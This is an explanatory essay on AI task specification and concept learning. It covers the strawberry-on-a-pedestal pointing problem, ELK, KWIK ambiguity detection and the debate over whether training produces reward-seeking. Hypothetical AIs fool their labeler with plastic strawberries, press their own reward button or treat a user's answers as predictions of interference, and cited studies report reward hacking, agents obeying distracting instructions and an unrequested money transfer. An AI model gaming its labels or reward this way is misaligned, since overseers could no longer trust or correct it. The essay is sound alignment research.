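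Cifuentes explains how this result can be true even though it sounds too strong. The goals in the theorem still refer to the real states, even though the agent cannot see them. To achieve the goals used in the proof, the agent only has to place the right bet with its first action and then move at random, since random movement eventually visits every state. It has to know the real probabilities to bet correctly, but it does not need to recognize any state when it gets there, so it may succeed without noticing. Cifuentes adds that the theorem might fail if the agent also had to reach its goals quickly.

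If the goals refer to observations, the guarantee may not hold. Cifuentes points out that when all states produce the same observation, an agent can be optimal for every such goal while knowing nothing about the underlying world. Skill at obtaining observations is therefore weaker evidence of a world model than skill at changing the world.

Neither theorem helps designers locate a concept in an agent. The observer starts with a list of states and recovers the probabilities of moving between them. To learn how the agent expects apricots to behave, the observer must already be able to give it goals about real apricots, which is what the designers were trying to achieve. If the agent instead took "apricot on the plate" to mean the camera image of one, its choices would reveal accurate probabilities about images rather than apricots.

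Richens and colleagues also note that an agent can be good at all these goals without knowing which variable causes which when they change at the same step. If an apricot and its camera image appear together, the transition probabilities may be the same whether the apricot causes the image or the image causes the apricot. According to an earlier result by Richens and Everitt, an agent does need causal knowledge if it has to cope with changes to the environment itself, such as somebody hanging a picture in front of the camera.

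## The task identification problem

Even if an agent's world model contains a variable for an apricot on a plate, someone still has to communicate to the agent that its current task is about that variable. Yudkowsky's *Task identification problem*, a short Arbital page from March 2016, defines the problem as communicating the next task to an AI and identifying which outcomes count as fulfilling it. Yudkowsky thought it looked mainly like a communication problem. He left the page as a stub that mostly grouped other pages on narrower problems.

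The stub mentions two things that could make communication harder. Designers might bar the AI from modeling human minds in detail, so it could not easily guess what its users meant. The AI's algorithm might also represent tasks in a fixed way, so that users would have to teach it with labeled examples instead of language.

### Pink cars

Arbital's *Safe plan identification and verification* describes a wider problem that includes the task identification problem. Users have to give the AI enough information to recognize outcomes in which it has done the task and to find an acceptable way of reaching one. They also have to be able to check that the AI's plan is acceptable.

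The usual example is a request to paint all the cars on Earth pink. To identify the task, the AI has to know that a white car under pink light is not a pink car. It could know this and still run over people on its way to the cars, or use poisonous paint because it is cheaper. Preventing such harms requires only enough knowledge of the users' values to tell what sort of world they would find acceptable once the cars were painted. Judging whether pink cars would make anyone's life better is part of the much larger project of learning human values as a whole.

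This is why task-directed AI seemed to need less specification. MIRI describes it as AI that pursues a semi-concrete objective in the world, such as building a million houses or curing cancer, with moderate human help to clarify the goal. This excludes an AI told to learn human values and do whatever people would approve of after enough reflection. MIRI hoped that task-directed systems could do enough to prevent global catastrophes, and that researchers could then work on more ambitious systems under less time pressure.

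*Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) gives a reason to expect that an AI with a narrow task can learn less about human values. The more outcomes an AI can influence, the more human values it has to represent accurately. A program that picks the next song needs to know only its listener's taste in music. How much less an AI can learn therefore depends on how much of the world its task affects, and painting every car on Earth would affect paint factories, traffic and many people's property. Much of the difficulty is in specifying what "just" means in "just paint the cars pink", and researchers have tried to capture this separately, with limits on an agent's side effects and effort.

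De Font-Reaulx also thinks human values are easier to predict than many alignment researchers assume. Anyone can guess that a stranger does not want a scorpion in the bedroom, because a scorpion threatens things that nearly everyone values. He proposes that the value of an outcome is its intrinsic value plus the difference it makes to other outcomes. For example, suppose Miriam values having the flu at −10 and not having it at 0, and a vaccination cuts her risk from 20% to 5%. If the vaccination has no intrinsic value, its total value to her is 0.05 × (−10) − 0.20 × (−10) = 1.5. An AI that knew why Miriam wanted the vaccination would also know not to book it for after the flu season, even if she never mentioned a date.

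If this is right, interpreting a task and learning a person's values use much the same kind of inference. De Font-Reaulx leaves open what an AI should do when someone wants something only because of a false belief, such as a smoker who thinks smoking is harmless.

### What examples leave open

Users who teach by example show the AI some cases that count and some that don't, but the AI may learn a different distinction from the one they intended. Taylor and colleagues illustrate this risk with an old parable about a neural network that the US army built to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. The network did so well on so little data that the researchers grew suspicious. In the photographs, all the Soviet tanks were in sunshine and all the American ones were under clouds, and the network had learned to tell them apart by brightness. The computer scientist Tom Dietterich told them a similar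 story from his laboratory, where a classifier seemed to recognize different types of bugs on microscope slides. The laboratory had made the slides for each type on different days, and the classifier was identifying the types by the size of the bubbles in the slides.

With two makes of tank and two kinds of weather, there are four kinds of photograph. The training set covers only Soviet tanks in sunshine and American tanks under clouds, so four rules fit it perfectly:

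| Label a photograph "Soviet" if | Soviet tank, cloudy | American tank, sunny |
|---|---|---|
| the tank is Soviet | Soviet | American |
| the day is sunny | American | Soviet |
| either is true | Soviet | Soviet |
| both are true | American | American |

The number of such rules grows very fast with the number of features. Ten yes-or-no features give 1,024 kinds of photograph, and a training set that covers 100 of them leaves 2⁹²⁴ rules that fit the data. A preference for simple rules eliminates most of these, but in the parable the simplest rule is the one about brightness.

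Learning a task by watching people has the same weakness as learning it from labeled examples. De Font-Reaulx imagines Ben taking a can of anchovies off a shelf. Ben may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and have misread the can. An AI that already knows Ben hates anchovies can guess that he made a mistake, but it can't tell this from the action alone.

The tank problem is easier to solve than the clamped apricot problem, in which no available test could separate the two goals. In the tank problem, two more labeled photographs, one of each missing kind, would be enough to separate them, assuming the AI interprets the labels as being about tanks. If it instead interprets its task as getting a certain label, even its own experiments can mislead it.

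### Knowing when to ask

A learner that noticed the gap in its data could ask for those two photographs. Taylor and colleagues call the problem of noticing such gaps inductive ambiguity identification. One formal treatment is "knows what it knows" (KWIK) learning, which Li, Littman and Walsh introduced in 2008.

MIRI explains KWIK as a game. There is a true rule h*, which the learner does not know but which belongs to its set of hypotheses H. In each round the learner receives an example x, whose true answer y = h*(x) is a probability, such as the probability that a person would label a certain picture a cat. The learner has two options:

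- It can give an estimate ŷ of the answer. If |ŷ − y| > ε, where ε is a tolerance agreed in advance, it loses the game.
- It can output ⊥, which means that the example is ambiguous. It then sees a person's label, which is 1 with probability y and 0 otherwise.

The learner succeeds if it never loses and outputs ⊥ only a limited number of times. With ε = 0.1 and a true answer of 0.9, an estimate of 0.85 is safe, but an estimate of 0.7 loses the game. Never losing is a much stricter requirement than a low error rate. Taylor and colleagues want such a guarantee because they have in mind systems for which even one error could be very harmful.

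In a simple example, a kitchen robot has seen ripe strawberries labeled "yes" and bananas and blueberries labeled "no", and the labels are always correct. It is considering three rules: "strawberries", "red fruit" and "small red objects". When it meets another ripe strawberry, all three rules give "yes", so it answers. When it meets a raspberry, the rules give different answers, so it asks. The answer "no" eliminates "red fruit" and "small red objects". With N rules and reliable labels, every question eliminates at least one rule, so the robot never needs more than N − 1 questions. If the labels are noisy, more labels are needed. To estimate a single probability to within 0.1 with 95% confidence, the robot needs 185 labels under a standard bound.

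KWIK does not assume that future examples will resemble past ones. This matters because an agent's own behavior can change what it encounters. Taylor and colleagues imagine the Soviets disguising their tanks as American ones once they learn the network exists.

However, KWIK assumes that the truth is among the learner's hypotheses. Suppose the robot's hypotheses about strawberries involve only shape, color and seed pattern, while its user wants something to eat. When the robot meets a wax strawberry, its hypotheses all agree that it is a strawberry, so the robot answers "yes" and loses. The robot asks only about distinctions that it already represents. MIRI concedes that the real world will not be in any learner's set of hypotheses, since the hypotheses have to fit inside the learner.

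Researchers have tried to weaken this assumption. Taylor and colleagues mention a variant of KWIK that tolerates some missing truths, but it may need a number of labels that grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, even for linear rules. If the number doubled with each dimension, 30 dimensions would take over a billion labels. MIRI's own approach starts from a prior Q, the system's initial probabilities for the possible rules, and supposes that Q is wrong but not too wrong. For every rule f, it requires

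Q(f) ≥ P(f) / k,

where P is the correct prior and k is a constant. If k is 10 and the correct prior gives a rule 20%, the system must give it at least 2%. MIRI had only initial results, which suggested that a system could avoid catastrophic behavior in some settings. The known efficient KWIK algorithms handled only simple sets of hypotheses.

*Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs* (Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues, 2025) presents a way for a language model to choose which clarifying question to ask. The model considers possible solutions to the task and picks the question expected to give the most information about which ones are acceptable. Suppose "get me some strawberries" could mean a large or a small pack, fresh or frozen, with all four combinations equally likely. Asking "fresh or frozen?" halves the possibilities and yields 1 bit of information. Asking "do you want a large frozen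 pack?" yields about 0.81 bits, and asking "do you want nice ones?" yields none. Kobalczyk and colleagues found that this method worked better than having the model think only about the questions.

Sometimes the user's request is clear enough, but the AI can't see well. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Active Perception for Embodied Disambiguation*, built a robot system that can move to get a better view, ask the user, or select an object. Moving can also help the robot ask a better question, since a robot that has read the labels on two jars can ask about them by name. But a robot that is sure a wax strawberry is the right object has no reason to look closer or ask.

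### An ordinary screwdriver

An agent can also avoid ambiguous cases. In the tank example, it would use the rule "both are true", which labels a photograph "Soviet" only if every plausible rule would. Taylor and colleagues suggest that a conservative concept could be defined similarly, as the set of cases that unambiguously count.

Their example is a system that learns to make screwdrivers from 10,000 examples of screwdrivers and 10,000 examples of other things. The simplest rule that separates the two groups may also admit extremely tiny screwdrivers, which are cheaper and easier to make. The narrowest rule admits only the 10,000 example screwdrivers, and the system cannot copy any of those exactly, so it would make nothing. The designers want a rule in between that leads the system to make a fairly average screwdriver.

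It is hard to say where in between. Suppose the system measures many independent features of each screwdriver and rejects any object that falls outside the middle 99% of screwdrivers on any one of them. With 100 features, it accepts only about 37% of ordinary screwdrivers, and with 1,000 features it accepts about 0.004%. The system therefore has to work out which features matter. Taylor and colleagues consider using a program that compresses each example into a few important features, but warn that the program may itself have strange edge cases.

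Optimization makes edge cases more likely to come up. A classifier that is reliable on ordinary screwdrivers may be very wrong about some odd object, and a system that searches for whatever the classifier labels a screwdriver with the highest confidence may well find that object. MIRI cites an image classifier that correctly labeled a picture of a panda with 57% confidence. After researchers made a tiny change to the picture, the classifier labeled it a gibbon with 99% confidence. Training on such altered pictures helps with those pictures, but there are others that the classifier still gets wrong.

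A conservative system would reject some good sandwiches, which MIRI considers acceptable if it avoids making toxic ones. The tradeoff would be worse if a toxic sandwich looked typical to the system, as the lunches with nuts did to the hospital robot.

### The argument from language models

Many of these ideas date from a time when researchers expected to teach machines mostly by example. People now give AI systems tasks in ordinary language, and can ask a language model for strawberries without first showing it labeled fruit. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Barnett (2023) argued that this should have made MIRI's researchers more optimistic.

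Barnett accepts that MIRI researchers never expected a superintelligent AI to have trouble understanding people. He claims they saw two difficulties, which were specifying a function that distinguishes good outcomes from bad ones and getting an AI to care about it. He thinks GPT-4 came close to solving the first, because anyone could ask it about an outcome and get a judgment about as good as an average person's. One of his examples comes from a 2017 talk by MIRI's Nate Soares, who used the scene in *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse has a magic broom fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. Barnett did not expect near-future systems to fail dramatically at tasks like this.

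Looking back a year later, Barnett emphasized behavior. He wrote that language models usually carry out instructions as the user meant them, whereas the older thought experiments had imagined a machine that followed a flawed goal to its logical extreme.

Yudkowsky replied that getting something into an AI's predictive model is different from getting it into the AI's preferences. He had always expected a superintelligence to be able to predict what people would approve of. Other commenters argued about whether having it in the predictive model at least made it easier to get into the preferences. A short program can now call a language model and ask it what is good. One critic objected that a short program could also dial a random phone number and ask whoever answers, and nobody thinks that solves much. Barnett's defenders answered that a stranger is slow and knows nothing about the situation,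 while a language model inside the AI could follow the AI's reasoning at every step.

I think the phone comparison is too dismissive, because the language model does make the intended concept easier to specify, though it also does this for other concepts. If a model has a million concepts, picking out one takes about 20 bits, whether it is "strawberry" or "whatever the user will accept as a strawberry". Another commenter made the related point that what matters is which of the goals that do well in training is simplest for a system that already has a good world model.

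Soares had a different objection. He thought the hard part was finding concepts that remain good when a powerful system optimizes for them, and that a model could answer ethical questions as well as a person without being able to do this. Suppose a model judges 99.9% of plans correctly. An agent that searches 10,000 plans for the one the model rates highest will encounter about ten misjudged plans. If one of those is a bad plan with the highest rating, the agent will choose it.

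### Concept, instruction and behavior

The dispute is easier to assess if three claims are kept apart:

- The system has the concept of a strawberry.
- The instruction picks out what the user wants.
- The system acts to bring that about.

The evidence for the claim about concepts is good, at least for everyday things like fruit. It is less clear for the concepts that would keep a powerful system within its task. One reply to Barnett argued that ideas such as low impact are not part of ordinary life, so a model would not learn them from human writing. Someone responded that people do write about them, and modern training data includes discussions of side effects and of when to stop. This does not show whether a model's version of these concepts would work in unfamiliar situations.

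Recent evidence casts doubt on the claim about instructions. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) analyzed 100 records of people working with AI agents on software. In 56% of them, the user's first instruction left out requirements that later proved necessary. The agent could have inferred 52% of the useful follow-up requirements from the project. Liu and colleagues also tested eight frontier models, including GPT-5.6-Sol, on software engineering and research tasks. When the models received a partial instruction instead of the full specification, their success rates fell by 53 to 67 percentage points.

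Some drop is to be expected, since no one can satisfy a requirement they have no way of knowing about. But letting the models make four submissions with feedback about the consequences did not close the gap, and having them plan first didn't either. Barnett is probably right that current models seldom take a request absurdly literally, but they still often miss what the user needs. De Font-Reaulx's account suggests that they would have to get better at working out why the user wants something and what else that reason requires.

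*The End of Reward Engineering* (2026) is more optimistic about language. It argues that turning human intentions into a numerical reward always loses something, while a description such as "minimize collisions while maximizing throughput" applies equally well to two robots or twenty, in a warehouse or a hospital. It proposes using a language model that understands the description to generate suitable rewards. Even if the model understands the description perfectly, robots trained on those rewards may, much like the apricot agent, learn to pursue something that merely coincided with the description during training.

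A system can also understand a clear instruction and do something else. In an example from *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026), a user asks an agent to request $30, but the agent proposes a transfer that would send the user's money away. The paper distinguishes this from errors caused by underspecified instructions. More detail might not have helped, since the instruction already specified a request.

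*No More, No Less* (2026) reports a subtler problem in agents that work through a computer's command line. The agents came across both useful cues and distracting instructions unrelated to the request. They often finished the task but carried out the distracting instructions too. In one case, three frontier agents all used the cue, but only Claude Opus 4.7 ignored the distractor. The agents that followed the distractors had the right task but went beyond it, which is roughly the failure that "just paint the cars pink" is supposed to rule out.

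Agents can also understand a task at the start but lose track of it over time. *Technical Report* (2025) evaluated goal drift by running language model agents through long simulations and then asking them what their goal was. Their answers generally matched their behavior, so they were apparently not hiding anything. But the longer the agents had spent on an instrumental phase of the work, the further their stated goals moved from the one in their original instructions.

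### Aiming at anything at all

None of this settles what a far more capable system would do. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) argue for optimism in reply to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book compares training to evolution, which selected people for reproduction but also left them with a taste for ice cream. Barnett and colleagues object that evolution could act only on the genome, whereas training adjusts every parameter of a network. They think training is more like bringing up a child. A person who grows up where everyone condemns lending at interest will very probably condemn it too. They add that models became much more compliant between GPT-1 and GPT-5, as developers found and fixed problems.

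Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a chatbot's friendliness is weak evidence about its motives, because its developers trained it until it acted friendly. Barnett and colleagues reply that one could equally suspect a coworker who brings in cookies of planning to poison the office. The comparison has some force, since a theory is not worth much if no good behavior could count against it. But people trust the coworker partly because they know a lot about what motivates other people. The two sides disagree about how much of that knowledge applies to a trained network.

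Soares's deeper worry is that such a system might not have a goal at all. He has long held that most of the alignment problem lies in directing powerful cognition at any target, rather than in choosing the target. He expects the first powerful minds to be a mess of mechanisms with no distinct part that holds a goal. What such a mind ends up pursuing would depend on how it resolved its internal conflicts as it reflected on itself. On this view, training a system to care somewhat about diamonds in some situations makes little progress on the diamond maximizer problem, which is to build a mind that pursues diamonds cleanly and consistently. Likewise, a system that fetches strawberries on request today might have no stable aim that involves strawberries.

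Such a system would not necessarily end up with a bad aim. One researcher who discussed the idea with Soares saw no strong reason to expect that a messy system pointed mostly at some goal would end up pursuing it, or that it wouldn't. Vojta Kovarik, replying to Barnett, took a middle position. He granted that current language models care about people's preferences, but said it was an open question whether they would do so robustly, without also caring about other things and without breaking down under much stronger optimization.

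*How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* questions whether safety requires such an exact aim. It argues that the most important motivations are those that make an AI reject opportunities for rogue behavior, and that these apply to actions more than to long-term outcomes. An AI could then be safe without valuing the same future as its users, as long as it rejected those opportunities in every dangerous situation it actually met. This target is less demanding than a perfectly specified goal, but designers would still have to convey what counts as rogue behavior. An AI that avoided rogue behavior could also still misidentify its task, for example by bringing its user a wax strawberry instead of a real one.

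## "Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger"

Teaching by example works only if the AI takes the labels to be about the objects. But a label also has its own causes, such as a person's judgment and the movement of a finger. An AI could learn this labeling process as its goal concept instead of the thing labeled. Yudkowsky described this pointing-finger problem on an Arbital page in 2016.

### A strawberry on a pedestal

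The AI's task is to get a strawberry onto the pedestal in front of its webcam. A person could do this by buying one at the supermarket and putting it there. To teach the AI what counts, User1 chooses objects and places them in front of the webcam. User2 watches the scene and presses a button to mark a positive example when she sees something that looks like a strawberry on the pedestal. After training, the AI can make its own objects and put them in the room, and User2 may continue giving feedback.

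The strawberry and the button press belong to a single chain of causes:

strawberry farm → strawberry → User1 carries it to the pedestal → strawberry on the pedestal → User2 sees it → User2 classifies it → User2 presses the button

The users mean the strawberry on the pedestal, but they can indicate it only through User2's judgment and her finger, which the strawberry influences. Other concepts also separate the positive examples from the negative ones fairly well, including "things that come from strawberry farms", "things that make User2 think she sees a strawberry" and "any events that end with the button going down". An AI with the concept about User2's thoughts could make a plastic strawberry that fools her. An AI with the concept about the button could build a small robot that sprouts legs, runs to the button and presses it. The button goes down in both cases, so both would be labeled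 successes.

In the clamped apricot problem, the training records gave no evidence for either goal over the other. The strawberry case can be worse, because the training data may favor the wrong concept.

### Why later links fit the labels better

The argument rests on four premises:

1. The labels come from the end of the chain.
2. Each link affects the label only through the links after it. A concept about a later link therefore takes account of whatever the earlier links contributed, but a concept about an earlier link cannot take account of what happens later.
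3. Training favors the concept that predicts the labels most accurately.
4. The AI understands the later links well enough to form concepts about them.

It follows that the AI will prefer a downstream concept. In the limit, the best classifier is "whatever makes the button go down".

The Arbital page illustrates the second premise with an accident. User2 slips on a banana peel and hits the button, which labels a scarf as a strawberry. Neither facts about strawberries or farms nor User2's idea of a strawberry can explain this label. To predict such labels, the AI has to learn that positive labels are more likely when there is a banana peel on the control room floor.

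Information theory has a precise version of this premise, called the data-processing inequality. If S is whether there is a strawberry, B is what User2 believes and L is the label, and S affects L only through B, then

I(S; L) ≤ I(B; L),

where I is the number of bits of information that one variable gives about another. Knowing what User2 believes is at least as useful for predicting her labels as knowing what is on the pedestal.

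But the inequality compares someone who knows S exactly with someone who knows B exactly, and a real AI has to estimate both. An AI that recognizes fruit well but has a crude understanding of people may predict the labels better from the fruit than from the people. The fourth premise is therefore essential, which is why Yudkowsky states the conclusion for the limit of advanced intelligence.

### A thousand labels

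Suppose User2 labels 1,000 scenes. In 15 of them, User1 has accidentally included a convincing fake strawberry, and User2 presses the button because she believes it is real. In another 5, her hand slips and she gives a label she did not intend. The other 980 labels are correct.

One way to compare concepts is by the length of the message needed to communicate all the labels to someone who already has the concept. If a concept gets a fraction e of n labels wrong, the message takes about

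n × [−e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e)] bits.

| Concept | Wrong labels | Bits needed for the labels |
|---|---|---|
| There is a strawberry on the pedestal | 20 | 141 |
| User2 believes there is a strawberry | 5 | 45 |
| The button goes down | 0 | 0 |

The concept also takes bits to describe, and a learner that balances accuracy against simplicity picks the concept with the lowest total. "User2 believes there is a strawberry" therefore beats "strawberry" unless it takes at least 96 more bits to describe. The labels are 2⁹⁶, or about 8 × 10²⁸, times as probable under the belief concept as under "strawberry". "The button goes down" beats the belief concept unless it takes at least 45 more bits to describe.

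More data with the same error rates makes the problem worse. With 10,000 labels, the belief concept's advantage over "strawberry" grows from 96 bits to 960. Even if the belief concept took 1,000 more bits to describe, it would overtake "strawberry" after about 10,400 labels.

These figures assume that the AI can recognize the fakes. Suppose that at first it is no better than User2 at telling plastic from fruit. All 15 fakes look like strawberries to it, so it sees only the 5 slips as errors, and "strawberry" takes 45 bits, the same as the belief concept. Then it learns to recognize plastic by the way it reflects light and rechecks its records. It now counts 20 errors, and "strawberry" takes 96 more bits than before, although no label has changed. This is why Yudkowsky thought the problem might first appear above a high threshold of intelligence. An AI that understood only strawberries during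 development could pass every check and come to understand User2 only later.

Predicting the slips requires a different kind of knowledge. If the AI sees only the pedestal, it cannot tell when User2's hand will slip, so "the button goes down" predicts no better than the belief concept. The button concept gains its 45 bits only if the AI can observe the control room or find a pattern in the slips. Mistakes that follow a pattern therefore matter more than random ones, and Yudkowsky wanted any toy model of the problem to include a labeler who makes them.

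Better labels shrink the gap but don't reverse it. If the 1,000 labels contained a single convincing fake and no slips, "strawberry" would need about 11 bits and the belief concept none, which still favors the belief concept by about 2,700 to 1. With perfect labels, all three concepts need 0 bits, and the choice among them depends entirely on the learner's prior. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* makes a similar point about reinforcement learning. The solution a model learns can depend on the strategies it starts with, because strategies that earn reward early get more practice.

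Perfect labels do not guarantee that a model learns the intended concept. *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025) reports an experiment in which training on correctly labeled outcomes made a model more likely to exploit its tests.

### Experiments that confirm the wrong concept

A scientist with three rival hypotheses would run an experiment for which they predict different results. The AI can do this too, but the results mislead it. To compare "strawberry" with "User2 believes there is a strawberry", it puts a realistic plastic strawberry on the pedestal. Of these two concepts, only the second predicts that User2 will press the button, and User2 does. If the AI allows for mislabeling at the rates in the 1,000 scenes, this one result favors the belief concept by about 50 to 1.

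The AI can then compare the belief concept with "the button goes down" by pressing the button itself while the pedestal is empty. It receives a positive label, which favors the button concept by about 200 to 1. Each experiment is sound in the ordinary sense, since the AI correctly learns what causes the labels. But the users meant the labels to carry information about strawberries, and the AI's intervention breaks the connection between labels and strawberries. Cohen and colleagues' idealized agent, which could not distinguish a message from what it refers to, has the same difficulty.

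Asking the users a question can work where the experiment fails, but only if the two concepts imply different answers. Suppose the AI shows User2 the plastic strawberry, tells her it is plastic and asks for a label. She doesn't press the button, but this doesn't distinguish between the concepts, because she no longer believes it is a strawberry. The AI would do better to ask about a hypothetical case, such as "If I fooled you with a plastic strawberry, would that count?" Under the belief concept she should say yes, but she says no. Yudkowsky suggests that the AI communicate in this way, by explicitly describing the alternative goal concepts or giving a detailed account of a case it has not carried out.

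Asking User2 works only if the AI treats her answer as evidence about the goal. An AI that has already decided its goal concerns the button could use her answer mainly to predict when she might interfere. The AI therefore has to ask while it is still uncertain what its task is, which is also when methods for detecting ambiguity apply.

### Banning downstream concepts

The users know which links they don't mean, so they could forbid the AI to use them. Yudkowsky considers a learning algorithm that looks for a direct relation between the object on the pedestal and the labels, and that cannot connect the two through its model of User2 or through forces on the button. He thought machine learning researchers of the time could start working on this.

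Even if the AI may use only properties of the object, its "strawberry" concept can still contain a model of User2, which the restriction was meant to exclude. The AI could learn that the button goes down for strawberries and also for plastic objects with a certain gloss, a certain spacing of seeds and no visible seam on the side facing User2's chair. These are all properties of the object, but together they describe what fools her. Yudkowsky compares this to the general pattern in which an AI whose designers block one solution finds the nearest unblocked one.

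With 1,000 labels, an addition to "strawberry" that correctly covers all 15 fakes saves 96 bits, so there is an incentive to include it if it takes fewer than 96 bits to describe. With 10,000 labels, such an addition saves 960 bits, which is enough to describe User2's habits in quite some detail.

The Arbital page lists several possible defenses. An algorithm might detect when a concept about the object starts to contain information that belongs in the model of User2. Strong regularization, which penalizes complicated solutions during training, might keep everything about User2 in one place. The designers might also freeze the complexity of the concept once the AI has learned it well enough, or use a causal model too coarse to hide such details. Yudkowsky thought the problem could be navigated, but did not work out any of these defenses.

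Suppose the designers freeze the complexity of the AI's concept of a strawberry at 200 bits. The AI then cannot simply add an 80-bit description of the fakes that fool User2, but it also cannot add an 80-bit description of white strawberries, which it might need if User1 starts buying them. It could still make room for exceptions that affected the labels by dropping some botany that never did. The designers would therefore have to protect the concept's content as well as limit its size.

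*Eliciting latent knowledge*, a 2021 report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit in Berkeley, examines a closely related problem. It describes a hypothetical AI that predicts what a security camera will show in a room with a diamond. The designers train a second component, the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They want the reporter to use what the AI knows about the diamond, but it may instead learn to predict what a person watching the video would believe. Both methods earn the same score whenever the person's answer is treated as correct.

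One proposal in the report penalizes the reporter for depending on downstream variables. The AI infers the theft before it predicts the video, so an honest reporter can answer from the earlier computation, while a reporter that simulates the viewer needs the predicted video. The penalty grows with how much the AI must compute before the reporter can answer. A second penalty, on the reporter's own computation, keeps it from reading only the earliest variables and deriving everything else itself.

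In the counterexample, a robber tampers with the camera before deciding whether to steal the diamond, and will steal it only if nobody can detect the theft. Once the AI has predicted the tampering, that is enough to establish that a viewer will believe the diamond is safe, but not whether the robber will steal it. A reporter can therefore use less computation than an honest one by stopping as soon as it can establish *either* that the diamond is safe *or* that a person will think so.

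The strawberry case allows the same shortcut. If a supplier sends either a real strawberry or a perfect plastic one, the AI can predict, before it knows which has arrived, that User2 will press the button. An event later in a causal chain is not always harder or slower to predict than the events that cause it.

Checking for the banned concept directly also has a weakness. Some proposals would train the reporter so that nobody could use it to predict people's answers, which is meant to rule out a simulation of a person. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* responds that the reporter could contain a simulation too scrambled to help with prediction. Unscrambling it might be harder than building a model of people from scratch, so passing the test would not show whether the reporter contained a simulation.

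These counterexamples show that the proposed training methods cannot guarantee the right concept, but they don't establish that ordinary training would produce a scrambled model of User2. ARC looks for methods that work in the worst case, and a method that fails there could still work on most systems people build.

### How much simplicity helps

A designer might hope to avoid bans altogether, because a strawberry seems much simpler than a person's beliefs about one. User2's psychology would surely take more than 96 bits to describe from scratch.

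But an AI that has learned from human writing already has a model of people for other purposes, and the concept "what the user takes for a strawberry" only has to refer to that model. If both concepts are equally natural to the system, picking out this one is as simple as picking out "strawberry". A preference for simplicity then makes little difference, and 15 fooled labels are more than enough to decide between them. *Fitness-Seekers* (2026), from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, gives simplicity as a reason to expect systems that seek reward. Seeking reward is a simple goal, and it leads to high scores without any reasoning about why scoring well would serve some other purpose.

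Designers could increase the penalty for complexity. Suppose the belief concept takes 20 more bits to describe than "strawberry", and the learner multiplies the number of bits needed to describe a concept by some factor before adding the bits needed to encode the labels. With 1,000 labels, any factor above 4.8 makes the learner choose "strawberry". With 10,000 labels, the factor has to exceed 48, so the penalty must grow with the data.

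A penalty that strong also prevents the AI from learning real exceptions. Suppose the AI starts with "small red fruit with seeds on the outside", and 15 of the 1,000 scenes contain white strawberries that User2 labels correctly. User2 again mislabels 5 other scenes. The crude concept disagrees with 20 labels, and a refined concept that includes white strawberries disagrees with 5. If the refinement takes 20 bits, the numbers are the same as before, so the learner rejects it. The penalty depends on how many labels an addition explains and how long it is, and the learner can't tell from either whether User2 was right.

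Another way to make the downstream concept more complex is to give the AI more to predict, for example by hiding extra cameras. Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* argues that this may not help much. The AI could notice the cameras or guess their locations from the designers' past actions, and the concept "what all the sensors will show" is hardly more complex than "what this sensor will show".

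Simplicity therefore helps most when the labels are nearly perfect and the AI does not yet understand its labelers. Simplicity can also help if designers tell the AI which labels to distrust, but this gives the AI information about the intended concept that the labels do not contain.

### Turner's objection

Even if "the button goes down" is the best classifier, the AI need not *want* the button to go down. In Yudkowsky's design it would, because the AI learns a classifier and then plans to bring about whatever the classifier accepts. Reinforcement learning, by contrast, usually adjusts a whole network, which may have no separate part that stores a goal. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that such a network will not generally come to value reward above all else.

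Turner begins with how reward changes a network during training. When an action leads to reward, the training algorithm makes similar actions more likely in similar situations. Suppose a person presses a reward button whenever a robot puts trash in a trash can. As the robot acts, its network is processing the trash, the can and the position of its arm, and the reward strengthens these computations. It strengthens computations about reward only if they were already happening and contributed to the action. Turner suggests replacing the word "reward" with "cognition-updater", which sounds less like something an agent would enjoy.

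The robot may later learn that it could press the button itself. Turner expects it to decline, because it has come to care about putting trash away and can predict that pressing the button would train it to press the button more and put away less trash. By the same reasoning, an AI that came to want strawberries on pedestals before it understood User2 would have a reason to avoid becoming an AI that wants button presses.

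Turner responds to the claim that training selects for agents that get high reward by arguing that it selects equally for everything that accompanies reward. For example, if the goal is the only red object in the training environment, selecting for reward also selects for reaching red objects. Evolution selected animals for genetic fitness, but people do not care mainly about their genetic fitness.

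This answer is strong when the labels are perfect, because the reward then matches the task. According to Redwood Research, several rival predictions about the motives of AI systems, including Turner's, are justified in the same way, by arguing that a system with those motives would score well in training. We therefore can't tell from scores alone which prediction is right.

### Small differences between reward and task

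When labels are imperfect, completing the task is not always the same as earning the reward. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied to Turner that once a system understands the world well, choosing the actions it expects to be rewarded will tend to outperform trying to complete the task. Training should therefore favor reward-seeking over time. This applies the accuracy argument to actions. Suppose User2 overlooks one real strawberry in 50 because it is unusually pale. An AI that just wants a strawberry on the pedestal earns its reward 98% of the time, while one that wants her to press the button avoids pale strawberries and earns it every time.

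Steve Byrnes, who works on brain-like AI, answered that an AI may never get that far. In its first few examples the task and the reward go together, so it may come to want either or both. If it mostly wants the task done, and understands its situation well enough by the time the two diverge, it can avoid the experiences that would change what it wants. Richard Ngo added that even without deliberately avoiding them, an agent might settle on another goal before exploring everything. Christiano thought incomplete exploration could protect the task only if the reward matched it perfectly in practice, which he called an extremely strong condition.

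Lukas Finnveden pointed out in a comment that the disagreement depends on how often reward and task diverge. If they diverge only in drastic cases, such as an AI seizing control of its reward, the AI can avoid those cases and Byrnes's story is plausible. It is less plausible if small differences are constant, as when people rate the AI's work and it can almost always earn slightly more reward by considering which action they will rate highest. Byrnes agreed, other things being equal, but replied that regularization could still favor the task even if reward-seeking earned slightly more.

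The pale strawberries and the 15 fakes are small, regular differences, so Finnveden's point applies to them. Turner's argument about the order of events is also weaker for language models than for the robot. The robot learns about trash before its reward button, whereas a language model has read about rewards, graders and tests before reinforcement learning begins, so training can strengthen thoughts about them from the start. Turner granted this in 2025 and now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, though he still doesn't expect it to arise spontaneously from ordinary training.

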